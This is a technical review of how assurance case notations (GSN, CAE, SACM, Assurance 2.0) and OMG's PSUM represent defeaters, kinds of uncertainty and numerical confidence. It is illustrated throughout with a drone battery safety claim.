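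The drafts for 2.4 include a new mapping, in OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, that represents a GSN challenge as a link with isCounter set to true. These links can end only at a goal or a strategy. The operator's log can therefore challenge the manufacturer's goal, but the objection about the gauges cannot target the solution, and the objection about the weather cannot target the arrow. SACM itself would allow both, so an author could avoid the restriction by using SACM's own elements.

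The mapping for CAE covers claims, arguments, evidence and the links between them. It has no separate element for a side-claim, which would become an ordinary sub-claim, or for the defeater node in Adelard's newer version of CAE. A developer could represent a defeater as a claim with a counter link to another claim or to an argument node. But the mapping does not let a link end at an evidence node, so the objection to the test log would again have to be attached elsewhere. The developer would also need another way to record whether a defeater is exact or ordinary.

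### What version 2.4 changes

The drafts for SACM 2.4 separate several things that version 2.3 combines in one list of states. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4* keeps only "asserted", "assumed" and "axiomatic" in that list. A separate setting, available for every element, now records whether the element needs more work. A defeated assumption can therefore still be recorded as an assumption.

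The draft also makes defeat a separate setting, isDefeated, which applies to every part of an argument, including references to evidence, so an author can now mark the test log itself as defeated. It replaces metaClaim with a link called "subject" that lets a claim be about any element. For example, the claim "The battery readings in this log are too high" could have the log as its subject.

In the 2.4 draft of OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, isDefeated can be true, false or empty, with empty meaning that nobody has determined whether the claim is defeated. These are close to the three values in Assurance 2.0, but isDefeated is false by default. Unless an author deliberately sets it to empty, a claim that nobody has examined looks the same as one that has survived a thorough review.

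In the draft, an undefeated claim makes the claim it supports undefeated, but if the link is a counter-inference, it defeats its target. Similarly, supporting evidence "undefeats" an assertion and counter-evidence defeats it.

These rules can conflict. The manufacturer's test log would undefeat the battery claim, while the operator's log would defeat it. Somebody has to decide which evidence should count, perhaps by defeating the link from the test log. OMG also proposes to record whether such a decision was based on an assessor's opinion (the default), the logic of the inferences or a rule that the user has specified.

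OMG's *Advanced Arguments*, an optional part of the draft, gives authors more control over how a defeat spreads. They can mark a supporting claim as necessary, sufficient or both. The default is "collective", meaning that all the supporting claims are necessary and together they are sufficient. This default would be wrong for a drone with a parachute, which may still be safe if the battery claim fails. It would also add a condition to many GSN arguments, because GSN's arrows do not make the supporting goals necessary.

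In OMG's example about a murder, Bill is more likely to be the killer because he has a yellow coat. This inference relies on another claim, that the killer wore a yellow coat. The counterclaim "the killer did not wear a yellow coat" is an undercutting defeater because it would defeat the inference even though Bill still has the coat. The draft provides a way to show exactly which step the defeater affects.

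*Advanced Arguments* also lets an author record whether an assertion is true separately from whether it is defeated, and express strength of belief in numbers. An author could mark the battery claim as defeated without declaring it false. The separate options for necessary and sufficient claims might also help with exact defeaters. A counter-inference that is both necessary and sufficient would make the target true whenever the objection is false, though a tool would have to support that reading.

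Another optional part of the draft supports reviews by several people. Each assessor can record a separate assessment, and later judgements override earlier ones, which remain on file. An assessor who thinks something is missing can add a "Gap" with a description, such as "no test flight took place below freezing". A Gap is SACM's closest equivalent to an assurance deficit. The assessor can also replace or delete parts of the case and mark a replacement as consistent, changed, obsolete, in need of revision or due for another check. The last marking would be useful if the drone's manufacturer changed its battery supplier. None of the markings means that somebody has accepted a doubt, so recording that would still require a note or a custom label.

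OMG does not expect diagrams to show assessments normally, so a reader with only a printed diagram could miss the Gap, even though it is in the data. OMG may change these details before it approves a formal version.

### Is SACM the best notation for weakeners?

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues concluded in their 2023 mapping study that SACM "may be the best" notation for representing weakeners. Their two main reasons were that it can exchange cases with other notations and that it can express more than those notations, including all three kinds of defeater.

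They wrote that version 2.3 provides more details on rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters, but did not say where. That version's definitions of claims, states and links do not name these kinds, and neither do its entries for defeated claims and counter links. Safety case authors can build all three from the general parts, as the drone listing shows, but the data does not record which kind each one is. OMG's definition of a defeated claim now usefully mentions counter-arguments, where it previously mentioned only counter-evidence, but it still does not classify defeaters.

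The judgement also rests on little evidence. Only two of the 39 studies represented weakeners in SACM, compared with six that used eliminative argumentation. In one of the two, Selviandro and colleagues present the symbols they designed. The other concerns Isabelle/SACM, which the University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* describes as a version of SACM inside the proof assistant Isabelle, for linking assurance cases to formal verification results. Having a symbol for a defeated claim, or working with a proof assistant, doesn't show that SACM helps engineers record doubts better.

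The study, citing the standard itself, adds that the University of York and Carnegie Mellon University have "vouched for" SACM. OMG lists both universities as contributors to the specification, so this is not an independent endorsement. Wei and colleagues, who also consider SACM more expressive than GSN and CAE, acknowledge that they were principal contributors to SACM.

The study's comparison with GSN was out of date. The study describes GSN's six basic nodes and two basic arrows and argues that GSN often needs extensions to represent weakeners. Its four examples of such extensions date from 2014 and 2015, and it does not discuss the dialectic extension of 2021. Wei and colleagues were right in 2019 that GSN had no specific means to express counter-arguments, but by 2023 this was no longer a reason to prefer SACM.

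SACM is arguably the best format for storing and exchanging doubts. It separates an objection from the decision about it, links counter-evidence to records of the documents, and lets software search all of this. Assurance 2.0 is better than SACM 2.3 for working out the consequences of an objection, because its rules cover the whole argument. Unlike SACM, both eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 also let the author mark a doubt as accepted.

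The table compares what each approach lets people challenge, mark and propagate.

| Approach | What a critic can challenge | What an author can mark | How the effects of a doubt spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN version 3 | Any node or arrow | Undeveloped or defeated | Experts decide |
| Eliminative argumentation | Claims, evidence and inference rules | Accepted evidence, residual doubts, unavailable evidence and undeveloped parts | The score pools the doubts; in the version by Diemert and colleagues, rules pass levels of confidence upwards |
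| Assurance 2.0 | Any node, including another defeater | Claims as true, false or unsupported; defeaters as addressed or residual | Fixed rules cover the whole argument |
| SACM 2.3 | Claims and links; documents only through links from other documents | One of six states on each claim or link | Automatically only from a cited claim to its citation; otherwise people decide |
| SACM 2.4 drafts | Claims, links and references to documents | Any part of the argument as defeated, undefeated or undetermined, and any element as unfinished | By an assessor's opinion, by the logic of the inferences or by the user's own rules |

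## Can any notation show aleatory, epistemic or ontological uncertainty as such?

An author can describe aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty in GSN, CAE or SACM 2.3, but only in words. None of these notations has a separate element for any of the three, so software can't find the epistemic uncertainties in a case the way it can find the claims. In their 2023 mapping study, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues reported that none of the approaches they reviewed represents these kinds of uncertainty, and that all of them represent only argument uncertainty. They suggest that the other three kinds are hard to represent because they stem from unpredictability, incomplete knowledge or unfamiliarity with the system.

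This explanation fits ontological uncertainty better than the other two. Engineers routinely describe unpredictability with probability distributions and incomplete knowledge with confidence intervals. The finding also depends on how the team classified its sources. Gansch and Adee's network for a car's camera has a place for all three kinds, but the team listed it as a way to mitigate uncertainty, not to represent it. (The network is not an assurance case, so the finding could still be right about assurance case notations.)

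### What authors can already write

The table shows sentences that the drone's manufacturer or a critic could write today.

| Kind | Sentence | Possible place |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | "The chance that this drone's battery runs out in flight is below 1 in 1,000" | Goal or claim |
| Aleatory | "Energy use varies from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 12.5" | Assumption |
| Epistemic | "The tests put a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.000998 on the chance of a flat battery" | Goal or claim |
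| Epistemic | "Test conditions: dry weather above freezing" | Context |
| Ontological | "The list of weather hazards may be incomplete" | Defeater or counter-claim |

The manufacturer's main claim is therefore a statement about aleatory uncertainty. But the notations have no type for uncertainty, that is, no label with a fixed meaning that software can rely on. The queries by Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues can list every defeater in a GSN diagram because defeaters have their own type in their ontology. Listing every uncertainty would require searching the text, and a search for "uncertain" would miss all five sentences in the table.

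Stating the type of uncertainty can also clarify what a sentence means. Suppose an engineer writes "there is a 5 per cent chance that the battery is too small". This could mean that 1 battery in 20 is too small because of variation in the factory. It could also mean that the engineer is 95 per cent sure that the design is adequate, so either every drone has the problem or none does. Inspecting each battery would help in the first case, but in the second the engineer needs to find out more about the design. If the engineer had to choose between "aleatory" and "epistemic", readers would know which was meant.

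### GSN nodes for superposed and entangled states

*Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Mjeda and Botterweck, 2020) proposes new types of GSN node with names from quantum physics. A "superposition" node is a goal with several possible outcomes. The "entangled" nodes beneath it represent those outcomes. Each has a belief between 0 and 1, and the beliefs must add up to 1. An ordinary GSN node has the type "classic". The mapping study does not list this proposal among the approaches that represent weakeners, although it was published within the period the study covers.

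Their example is Duckietown, a model town for teaching and research, where small self-driving robots with a single camera must avoid pedestrians known as Duckies. The top goal is that the robots will not hit any Duckies. One goal beneath it deals with the Duckies that a robot detects. The other, a superposition node, is to identify and mitigate the risks from Duckies that are difficult to detect. It leads to two entangled nodes:

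- "All mitigations are identified and are sufficient", with a belief of 0.9.
- "Fault response and violation strategy include feedback to accident log", with a belief of 0.1.

A robot could have sufficient mitigations and also send feedback to an accident log, so the two beliefs need not add up to 1. For the drone, two mutually exclusive claims would be "the battery is adequate for winter flights" and "the battery is not adequate for winter flights". Even then, a belief of 0.9 would not show whether the doubt came from variation between flights or from a lack of winter tests. Mjeda and Botterweck hope that future tools will store such nodes in quantum memory, but their example needs only ordinary probabilities.

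Another part of the proposal looks more useful. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that was still a draft at the time, gives authors long lists of prompts, including one about black ice. Mjeda and Botterweck add a field to each GSN node that records whether the prompt it answers is mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or an example. A tool could use this field to find unanswered mandatory prompts. The drone's manufacturer never thought of ice, so a prompt about it would have helped more than a superposition node.

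This is a position paper with one partial diagram. Mjeda and Botterweck did not build a tool, ask safety engineers to use the nodes, or compare them with ordinary GSN. They left for later work the task of updating the beliefs from live data.

### Tracking possible causes during hazard analysis

*Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) addresses an earlier stage, the hazard analysis that a safety case later relies on. In its hypothetical example, a junior engineer at a meeting before a flight trial wonders whether having several tasks at once might distract the pilot, but isn't sure that this matters and keeps quiet. The paper's method has a separate category for such worries, "plausible-but-uncertain", so the team can keep them on file until somebody knows more.

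To help people think of possible causes, they compiled a checklist from the literature on more than 30 safety topics. It has six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. In the matching "HOT-PIE" diagram, each person, device or other object is a hexagon with one corner for each heading. An arrow between the corners of two hexagons shows a way one object might affect the other.

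They tried this on the worked example in ARP4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. The example concerns a fictitious aircraft, and they looked at how it slows down on the ground. They found three possible causes of trouble that were not obvious in the original analysis:

- The pilot may be distracted while the aircraft slows down.
- A wet runway may prevent the automatic brake's sensor from detecting that the aircraft has landed.
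- The ground crew may lack training for emergencies in bad weather.

They would feed the first two back into the hazard analysis immediately and keep the third on file as plausible but uncertain. The ground crew might turn out to follow an international runway safety programme, or to have an emergency procedure that conflicts with the pilot's.

The original example already listed wet and icy runways among the conditions to consider, so for the second cause the method added only a mechanism. The method might add more where engineers work from diagrams that omit the weather. Leong and colleagues examined ten types of diagram from the British Ministry of Defence's architecture framework and found that eight did not represent the environment and two represented it only partially. An engineer at the drone's manufacturer who went through the checklist would at least see weather listed there.

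Leong and colleagues applied the method themselves, so the examples don't show what other engineers would find with it. They also leave open how well it scales to large systems and how to judge whether it is worth the extra steps. They suggest recording the uncertain causes in a confidence argument of the kind that Hawkins and colleagues proposed, but do not develop the idea. The "plausible-but-uncertain" status is therefore part of the hazard analysis and has no counterpart in the GSN diagram.

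### Assurance cases that change at runtime

A team can let the assurance case change as experience with the system grows, rather than describe an uncertainty more precisely. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues trace such dynamic safety cases to a 2015 paper by Denney and colleagues. *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* (Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge, 2023) proposes extending GSN with monitors, which check evidence from the car's sensors while it drives, and mechanisms that rearrange the argument when conditions change.

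Belle and colleagues plan to deal with aleatory uncertainty during design and epistemic uncertainty at runtime. By "epistemic" they mean unknown unknowns, as does the mapping study, which Belle and Lethbridge also worked on. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty. Belle and colleagues think an author can neither model nor measure it in advance, so they would use machine learning to predict unfamiliar situations from sensor data. Once the software had identified such a situation, it could be added to the assurance case as a known risk, and the manufacturer could pass the information to its other cars. If confidence in the car's safety fell below a threshold, the car could pull over or look for more evidence.

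For the drone, a monitor could compare the charge used on each flight with the manufacturer's prediction. On an icy flight, the charge would fall faster than predicted, and the monitor could trigger a landing even if nobody at the company had thought of ice. In a GSN diagram, the monitor could appear beside the assumption that test flights are representative. The monitor would still need an accurate gauge, and it would have to detect the problem early enough for the drone to land.

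Belle and colleagues had not built or tested any of this. They planned experiments on tasks such as identifying pedestrians, and noted that the formal checks they wanted might be too slow for a moving car. Predicting unfamiliar situations is the hardest part of the plan, because the learning software may fail in the same situations as the driving software.

### OMG's metamodel for uncertainty

OMG's *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024) provides the types that assurance case notations lack. PSUM is a general metamodel for uncertainty in engineering models, and OMG published version 1.0 in December 2024. Its main elements are these:

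- A **belief statement** puts into words something that a "belief agent" believes. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a machine.
- An **uncertainty** is a lack of information about some topic in a belief statement.
- An **indeterminacy source** is the situation behind the uncertainty, such as missing information, insufficient resolution or non-determinism.
- An **effect** is what may result from the uncertainty. It can be another uncertainty, so a modeller can build a chain.
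- A **measurement** puts a value on a feature such as precision, accuracy or degree of belief.

PSUM gives each uncertainty a nature, either aleatory or epistemic, and a kind, which records whether the doubt is about content, the environment, a location, an occurrence or a time. A third field records whether more information could remove the uncertainty fully, partially or not at all. PSUM can also keep a history of changes. In a smart home example, the probability that the system fails to start monitoring the doors and windows falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and the model retains both figures.

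Because these fields have fixed values, OMG can define rules for them. An aleatory uncertainty must be irreducible, and an epistemic one must be at least partially reducible. Under these rules, an engineer who planned to use wind forecasts to reduce the variation in the drone's energy use could not label all of that variation aleatory. The engineer would have to record the effect of wind separately, as epistemic.

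OMG breaks its own rule in an appendix example where two sensors on a car disagree about whether there is an obstacle ahead. It classifies each sensor's imprecision as aleatory but also as partially reducible, because further sensors would help. It also gives the imprecision a kind, "MeasurementUncertainty", that is not among the five in the standard. Software would catch both mistakes, which is a good argument for having types. But the example also suggests that even specialists struggle to distinguish "aleatory" from "reducible".

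PSUM links any evidence for a belief to the elements SACM uses for documents and other artefacts. The drone's test log could therefore support both a belief in PSUM and a claim in SACM. Tools that follow the standard don't have to support this link. It also doesn't extend to SACM's claims, so a modeller needs another way to attach an uncertainty to a claim.

### PSUM in SysML v2

PSUM has no diagrams or textual language of its own, so engineers need to build it into a language they already use. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) does this for SysML v2, OMG's language for describing the structure and behaviour of systems. With this extension, an engineer can label part of a model as a belief statement, an uncertainty, an indeterminacy source or an effect.

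In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a car keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. Its change from waiting for a signal to deciding what to do is uncertain because something may block the radar. The model includes one version of this step for a clear radar and another, with a high-impact collision risk attached, for a blocked radar. In another example, a wheel has a nominal diameter of 33 inches and a possible error of 1.5 per cent, so the fuel calculation uses a range from 32.505 to 33.495 inches instead of a single value.

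They tested the extension on seven public models with a total of 3,685 lines:

| | All seven models | Drone model only |
|---|---|---|
| Belief statements | 28 | 1 |
| Uncertainties | 115 | 16 |
| Effects | 14 | 0 |
| Indeterminacy sources | 91 | 8 |
| Alternative states of those sources | 178 | 16 |

The counts show that the labels fit many kinds of model, but not that they are right or useful. Zhang and colleagues added the labels by hand, and acknowledge that another team might have chosen differently. Even their labels for the blocked radar are debatable, because they call the radar's condition non-deterministic but the resulting uncertainty epistemic. Their extension did not yet have automatic checks for consistency. They say that it may help people find further uncertainties, but that this needs empirical evidence.

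Nearly every source has exactly two states, which in the published examples are usually "operational" and "not operational". These states would not capture the problem with ice, because a battery that runs down early on an icy flight may be working properly.

The extension also leaves out several parts of PSUM that would matter in a safety case. It does not record who holds a belief, because Zhang and colleagues assume it is the modeller, and it leaves the history of an uncertainty to other software. It also omits PSUM's evidence element, the one that connects to SACM.

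SACM 2.4 may make the connection easier. OMG intends this version to be embeddable in other modelling languages and able to refer to elements in other models. It also draws on concepts from KerML, the formal basis of SysML v2. An engineer might then keep the drone's design, its uncertainties and its safety argument in linked models. Nobody seems to have published an example of this yet, or an extension of GSN, CAE or SACM with separate elements for all three kinds of uncertainty.

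### A sketch for the drone

The simplified listing shows how PSUM could describe the drone claim when nobody has tested the drone in cold weather. It does not come from either standard, and the label linking the claim to the belief statement is invented for this example.

```
SACM 2.3
C1  Claim: "The chance that this drone's battery runs out
    in flight is below 1 in 1,000"
    tagged value: psum = B1
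A1  ArtifactReference: log of 3,000 test flights

PSUM 1.0
B1  Belief statement: same text as C1
    agent: the manufacturer
    evidence: empirical, linked to the log in A1
U1  Uncertainty: on which flights the battery runs out
    nature: aleatory         reducibility: irreducible
    kind: occurrence         pattern: random
U2  Uncertainty: the exact chance per flight
    nature: epistemic        reducibility: partial
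    kind: content
    source: insufficient resolution (only 3,000 flights)
    measurement: 95% upper bound of 0.000998
U3  Uncertainty: how cold weather affects the chance
    nature: epistemic        reducibility: partial
    kind: environment
    source: missing information (no flight below freezing)
```

Software could now find every uncertainty that results from missing information, and somebody could plan winter flights to deal with U3. But the types do not show which uncertainties weaken the case. U1 is no reason to doubt the claim, because the claim already allows for some flat batteries. U2 is compatible with the claim as long as the bound stays below 1 in 1,000. U3 is a serious objection, but it has the same nature and reducibility as U2. An engineer would still have to draw U3 as a defeater in the argument, because PSUM has no rule that changes the state of a SACM claim.

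### Representing what nobody has thought of

The listing omits ice, and adding an "ontological" option to PSUM would not fix that. Once somebody names ice, it becomes an epistemic uncertainty, and an entry that names nothing specific would apply equally to every drone.

Authors can improve on an empty entry by recording where they have and have not looked. An entry such as "Nobody has searched for hazards related to weather" gives a reviewer a place to start, even though it doesn't name a hazard. A checklist like the one by Leong and colleagues could produce such entries automatically by flagging any heading with nothing under it.

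A case can also record how often the model is wrong. The manufacturer's normal distribution, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12.5, predicts about 0.7 flat batteries in 1,000 flights. Five in an operator's log of 1,000 flights would therefore be a surprise, with a probability below 1 in 1,000 if the model is right. A monitor could report this even if the cause is unknown.

The number of surprises can't show whether the model has a wrong value or omits something. If customers' flights used 68 per cent of a charge on average instead of 60, the same formula would give a chance of

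$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{100-68}{12.5}\right)\approx 0.005$$

which also predicts five flat batteries in 1,000 flights. To distinguish this from ice, an engineer would have to look at the other flights in the log. A higher average would show up across the whole log, while ice would leave most flights unchanged and make a few of them much worse.

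## Can numbers attached to an argument express its uncertainty?

The number in the drone manufacturer's claim, "below 1 in 1,000", is about flat batteries, not how strongly to believe the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call a number like this internal, because the author argues for it inside the case. They call a figure for how far to trust the finished argument external. If an author is 94 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, the 94 per cent is external and the 1 in 1,000 is internal.

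External numbers are attractive because they can express degrees of doubt. Under the fixed rules of Assurance 2.0, a claim with one small open doubt and a claim with no evidence are both "unsupported". *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) makes the same criticism of qualitative defeaters in general, arguing that they either refute their target or leave it unchanged. This is true of most of the notations, but not of the graded levels of Diemert and colleagues.

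### Adding up doubts

The simplest calculation comes from Assurance 2.0. The author estimates the probability that each item at the bottom of the argument is true. The doubt about an item is one minus that probability, and the doubt about a broader claim is the sum of the doubts directly beneath it, including the side-claim. Suppose the claim that the drone is acceptably safe to fly over farmland rests on a battery claim with a doubt of 0.02, a motor claim with a doubt of 0.03, and a side-claim, with a doubt of 0.01, that nothing else matters. The doubt about the farmland claim is then

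$$0.02+0.03+0.01=0.06$$

which leaves a confidence of 0.94.

This works because every step in Assurance 2.0 should be deductive, so the farmland claim can be false only if at least one of its three supporting claims is false. The probability of that is never more than the sum of the separate doubts, however the three claims depend on one another, so 0.06 is an upper limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a less cautious method, which multiplies the confidences:

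$$0.98\times0.97\times0.99\approx0.941$$

This is correct if the three claims are independent. If the claims are dependent, a reasonable estimate may fall outside the range between the two methods' results. They expect any reasonable estimate to lie within that range, though they consider neither method "correct". In their example of dependent claims, one operating system kernel separates a computer's tasks both in time and in memory, so the two claims about separation will tend to be true or false together. If a single fault lay behind all three doubts about the drone, the doubt about the farmland claim would be 0.03, well below both estimates.

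Both methods give low confidence for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case in which every claim rests on three narrower claims and a side-claim, starting from a confidence of 0.99 in each item at the bottom. Multiplication gives 0.96 one level up, then 0.85, 0.52 and 0.07 at the next three levels. Adding up the doubts gives a confidence of zero at the fourth level. Yet modern aircraft, whose safety depends on much larger arguments, have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this partly to aircraft having many backups and control systems that correct small errors within a few cycles. A generic calculation ignores these features.

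They therefore let users adjust the results by hand, for instance to give more credit to a step that rests on a strong theory. Users can do the same with defeaters. A strict calculation would give zero confidence to any claim under attack, and the zero would pass up to the top claim. In Clarissa, the Assurance 2.0 software, a user can instead leave the claim's confidence unchanged or reduce it only partly. This provides the "weaker but still valid" status that GSN's experts needed a symbol for, though the user has to decide how much weaker the claim is.

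### Belief functions on a GSN argument

A single probability doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. An engineer who gives a probability of 0.5 to "the battery can cope with winter" may have mixed test results, or may know nothing about winter. Dempster-Shafer theory, the evidence theory that Gansch and Adee used for their car's camera, distinguishes these two cases. The engineer divides a total of 1 among belief that the claim is true, disbelief (belief that it is false) and uncertainty, which is the part assigned to neither. Evenly mixed results could give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while complete ignorance gives 0, 0 and 1.

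*Safety arguments and confidence quantification* describes how the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS applies these three quantities to GSN. A more recent paper in this line of research, *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, writes the relation between evidence and goal as logical expressions and quantifies the uncertainty of each one. Engineers can then express uncertainty about the evidence, the step from the evidence to the goal, or both.

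For the drone, suppose an engineer has a belief of 0.9 that the test log is correct, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The engineer also has a belief of 0.6 in the expression "if the log is correct, the chance of a flat battery is below 1 in 1,000", and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted because all the tests took place in mild weather. The belief in the manufacturer's claim is then

$$0.9\times0.6=0.54$$

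The disbelief depends on a separate statement, "if the log is wrong, the chance is 1 in 1,000 or more". A faulty gauge does not drain a battery, so the engineer has no reason to believe this statement, and the disbelief is $0.05\times0=0$. The remaining 0.46 is uncertainty.

This is a fair picture of the situation, but it depends on how the engineer arrived at 0.6. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* collects such judgements from experts and converts them into numbers, but an expert who is "fairly sure" may not mean 0.6 or any other number. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* objects that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs", and both papers propose a purely qualitative alternative.

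### Subjective logic and the test flights

Subjective logic uses the same three quantities and adds a base rate, the probability someone would assume without any evidence, often 0.5. Together the four numbers form an "opinion". Unlike an expert's 0.6, an opinion can come straight from a count of successes $r$ and failures $s$:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

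Here $b$ is belief, $d$ is disbelief and $u$ is uncertainty. The prior weight $W$, usually 2 for a true-or-false question, controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence comes in. Before the first test flight, uncertainty is 1. After one successful flight it is 2/3, and after 3,000 successes and no failures

$$b=\frac{3000}{3002}\approx0.9993,\qquad u=\frac{2}{3002}\approx0.0007$$

It would be easy to write 0.9993 beside the manufacturer's goal, but this is an opinion about a different statement, that a flight will end without a flat battery. The goal is that the *chance* of a flat battery is below 1 in 1,000. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the possible values of that chance. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the goal is true is

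$$1-0.999^{3001}\approx0.95$$

Confusing the two statements would shrink a doubt of about 1 in 20 to less than 1 in 1,000.

Neither figure reflects the miscalibrated gauge or the mild weather, because the formula's only inputs are the two counts and the prior weight. The same counts from well-instrumented tests run in every season would also give a belief of 0.9993.

Adding the operator's log, with its 995 successes and 5 failures, gives a belief of $3995/4002\approx0.9983$, a disbelief of $5/4002\approx0.0012$ and an uncertainty of $2/4002\approx0.0005$. The uncertainty has fallen even though the two logs conflict, because "uncertainty" in this formula measures only how little data there is.

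### Doubt about the inference itself

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, represent the missing doubts by attaching opinions to the support links of a GSN argument as well as to its goals, solutions and assumptions. Each link needs one opinion on how likely the goal is to be true if its support is true, and another on how likely it is if its support is false. For the drone, doubts about the gauge would lower the opinion on the log, and the mild weather would lower the first opinion on the link. An argument behind an assurance claim point could justify these opinions.

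The way to combine several supporting goals depends on why the author included them:

- If the goal needs all of them, their opinions are multiplied in a version of logical "and".
- If any one of them would be enough, a version of logical "or" applies.
- If they are separate sources of evidence for the same claim, the author fuses them. One formula suits independent sources, another suits sources that overlap, and a third gives more weight to sources that deserve more confidence.

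An assumption can stay attached to a goal as a condition, so that the result means "true if the assumption holds". Or the author can include doubt about the assumption in the goal's own opinion and mark the assumption as used, so that nobody counts the same doubt twice.

Herd and colleagues apply the rules to a small argument about two hazards. One lower-level goal has no evidence, and three others have one item each. They give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for the case where the support is true. The table shows the opinion on the top goal for three sets of evidence.

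| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about any item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete belief in all three items | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even perfect evidence leaves an uncertainty of 0.14, and all of it comes from the links. Plain GSN has no way to show this.

The example's other setting, which gives the goal total disbelief if the support is false, is harder to defend. Herd and colleagues call it conservative, but it would make a wrong test log count as proof that the drone's battery is inadequate. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Assurance 2.0 avoids it by treating the claim as unsupported instead of false. A user of the new rules could also avoid it by entering total uncertainty for the goal when the support is false.

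Herd and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Some of the formulas assume that pieces of evidence are independent, but developers often calculate several measures from the same data. Larger arguments also need more opinions from experts. The paper covers support and context but not GSN's Challenges arrows, although some of the same researchers published another paper on defeaters in 2025.

Other methods do include defeaters. *Certus* (2025) is a language for describing confidence with fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong to a category such as "high" to some degree. A defeater, which people can believe to varying degrees, lowers confidence in its target. Users write the formulas for combining confidence, so the software first checks that each formula satisfies 12 rules about defeaters. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a tool that calculates belief, disbelief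 and uncertainty from the number of defeaters ruled out, such as 15 out of 29. The tool's results therefore have the same weaknesses as the $i|n$ score of eliminative argumentation.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

A method can be applied exactly as specified and still produce a figure that nobody should trust. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative such as subjective logic, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer.

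Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed them to create extreme cases. They kept the original weights and formulas as far as possible, so that a method's supporters could not blame the choice of settings. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. The other three did not pass the test either: two came without a worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable. (Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the study mistakenly has all twelve failing.)

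The table shows three of the changes. The first two concern the same Dempster-Shafer method, and the third concerns a method that uses a Bayesian network.

| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence for one of 21 hazards becomes almost worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Engineers then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard | 0.765 | 0.079 |
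| Trust in the completeness of the hazard list falls from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent | 0.900 | 0.864 |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides a serious problem with the remaining one. Under the method, the argument would still count as acceptable, although an engineer should stop and investigate. In the second row, only the way of counting hazards changes, not the system or the evidence. The third row implies that someone who completely distrusts the list of hazards should still be 86 per cent confident that the system is safe.

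Another method scores a list of hazards partly on whether someone else checked it and whether there is information about the competence of the people involved. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence, one of whom checks the other's work. Their list could get the highest score, because the records of their incompetence count as information about competence.

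Only two of the methods had any empirical support. In an experiment with 31 Master's students, one method's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one step on a five-point scale, but the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. In a survey about the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but their opinions do not show that it would. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

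They suggest three ways to get such evidence. Researchers could check whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

The study is older than most of the methods described above, but its tests are easy to apply to them. Adding up doubts passes the first test, because a single hazard with a doubt of 0.9 gives the top claim a doubt of at least 0.9. But the total depends on how people count hazards. If an engineer splits one hazard with a doubt of 0.01 into 19 smaller ones and gives each a doubt of 0.01, the total rises to 0.19. The engineer should divide the original doubt among the parts, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Subjective logic has trouble with the first test when somebody pools conflicting evidence, as with the drone's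 two logs.

### Using numbers to direct effort

Graydon and Holloway answer three possible defences of calculating confidence. The first is that a method may be accurate on average despite some odd results, but supporters would need studies of typical users to show this. The second is that people have to assess confidence somehow, but a number of unknown quality may inspire more trust than an equally uncertain verbal judgement. The third is that calculation is systematic, but a systematic method can be consistently wrong. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. They recommend recording the reasons behind each defeater and its possible impact.

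In their reply to the study, Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the twelve methods failed because each tried to check whether an argument is sound and measure confidence in it at the same time. Assurance 2.0 uses logic to check soundness and, strictly speaking, applies numbers only to arguments that have passed. In the example with 21 hazards, a reviewer would attach a defeater to the worthless evidence, and the top claim would stay unsupported until somebody dealt with the defeater.

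This is a good answer to the problem of hidden evidence if a reviewer notices it. But it gives no reason to trust the starting figures, which Bloomfield and Rushby admit can vary greatly between assessors. In 2024 they still planned to try Graydon and Holloway's examples on their own software.

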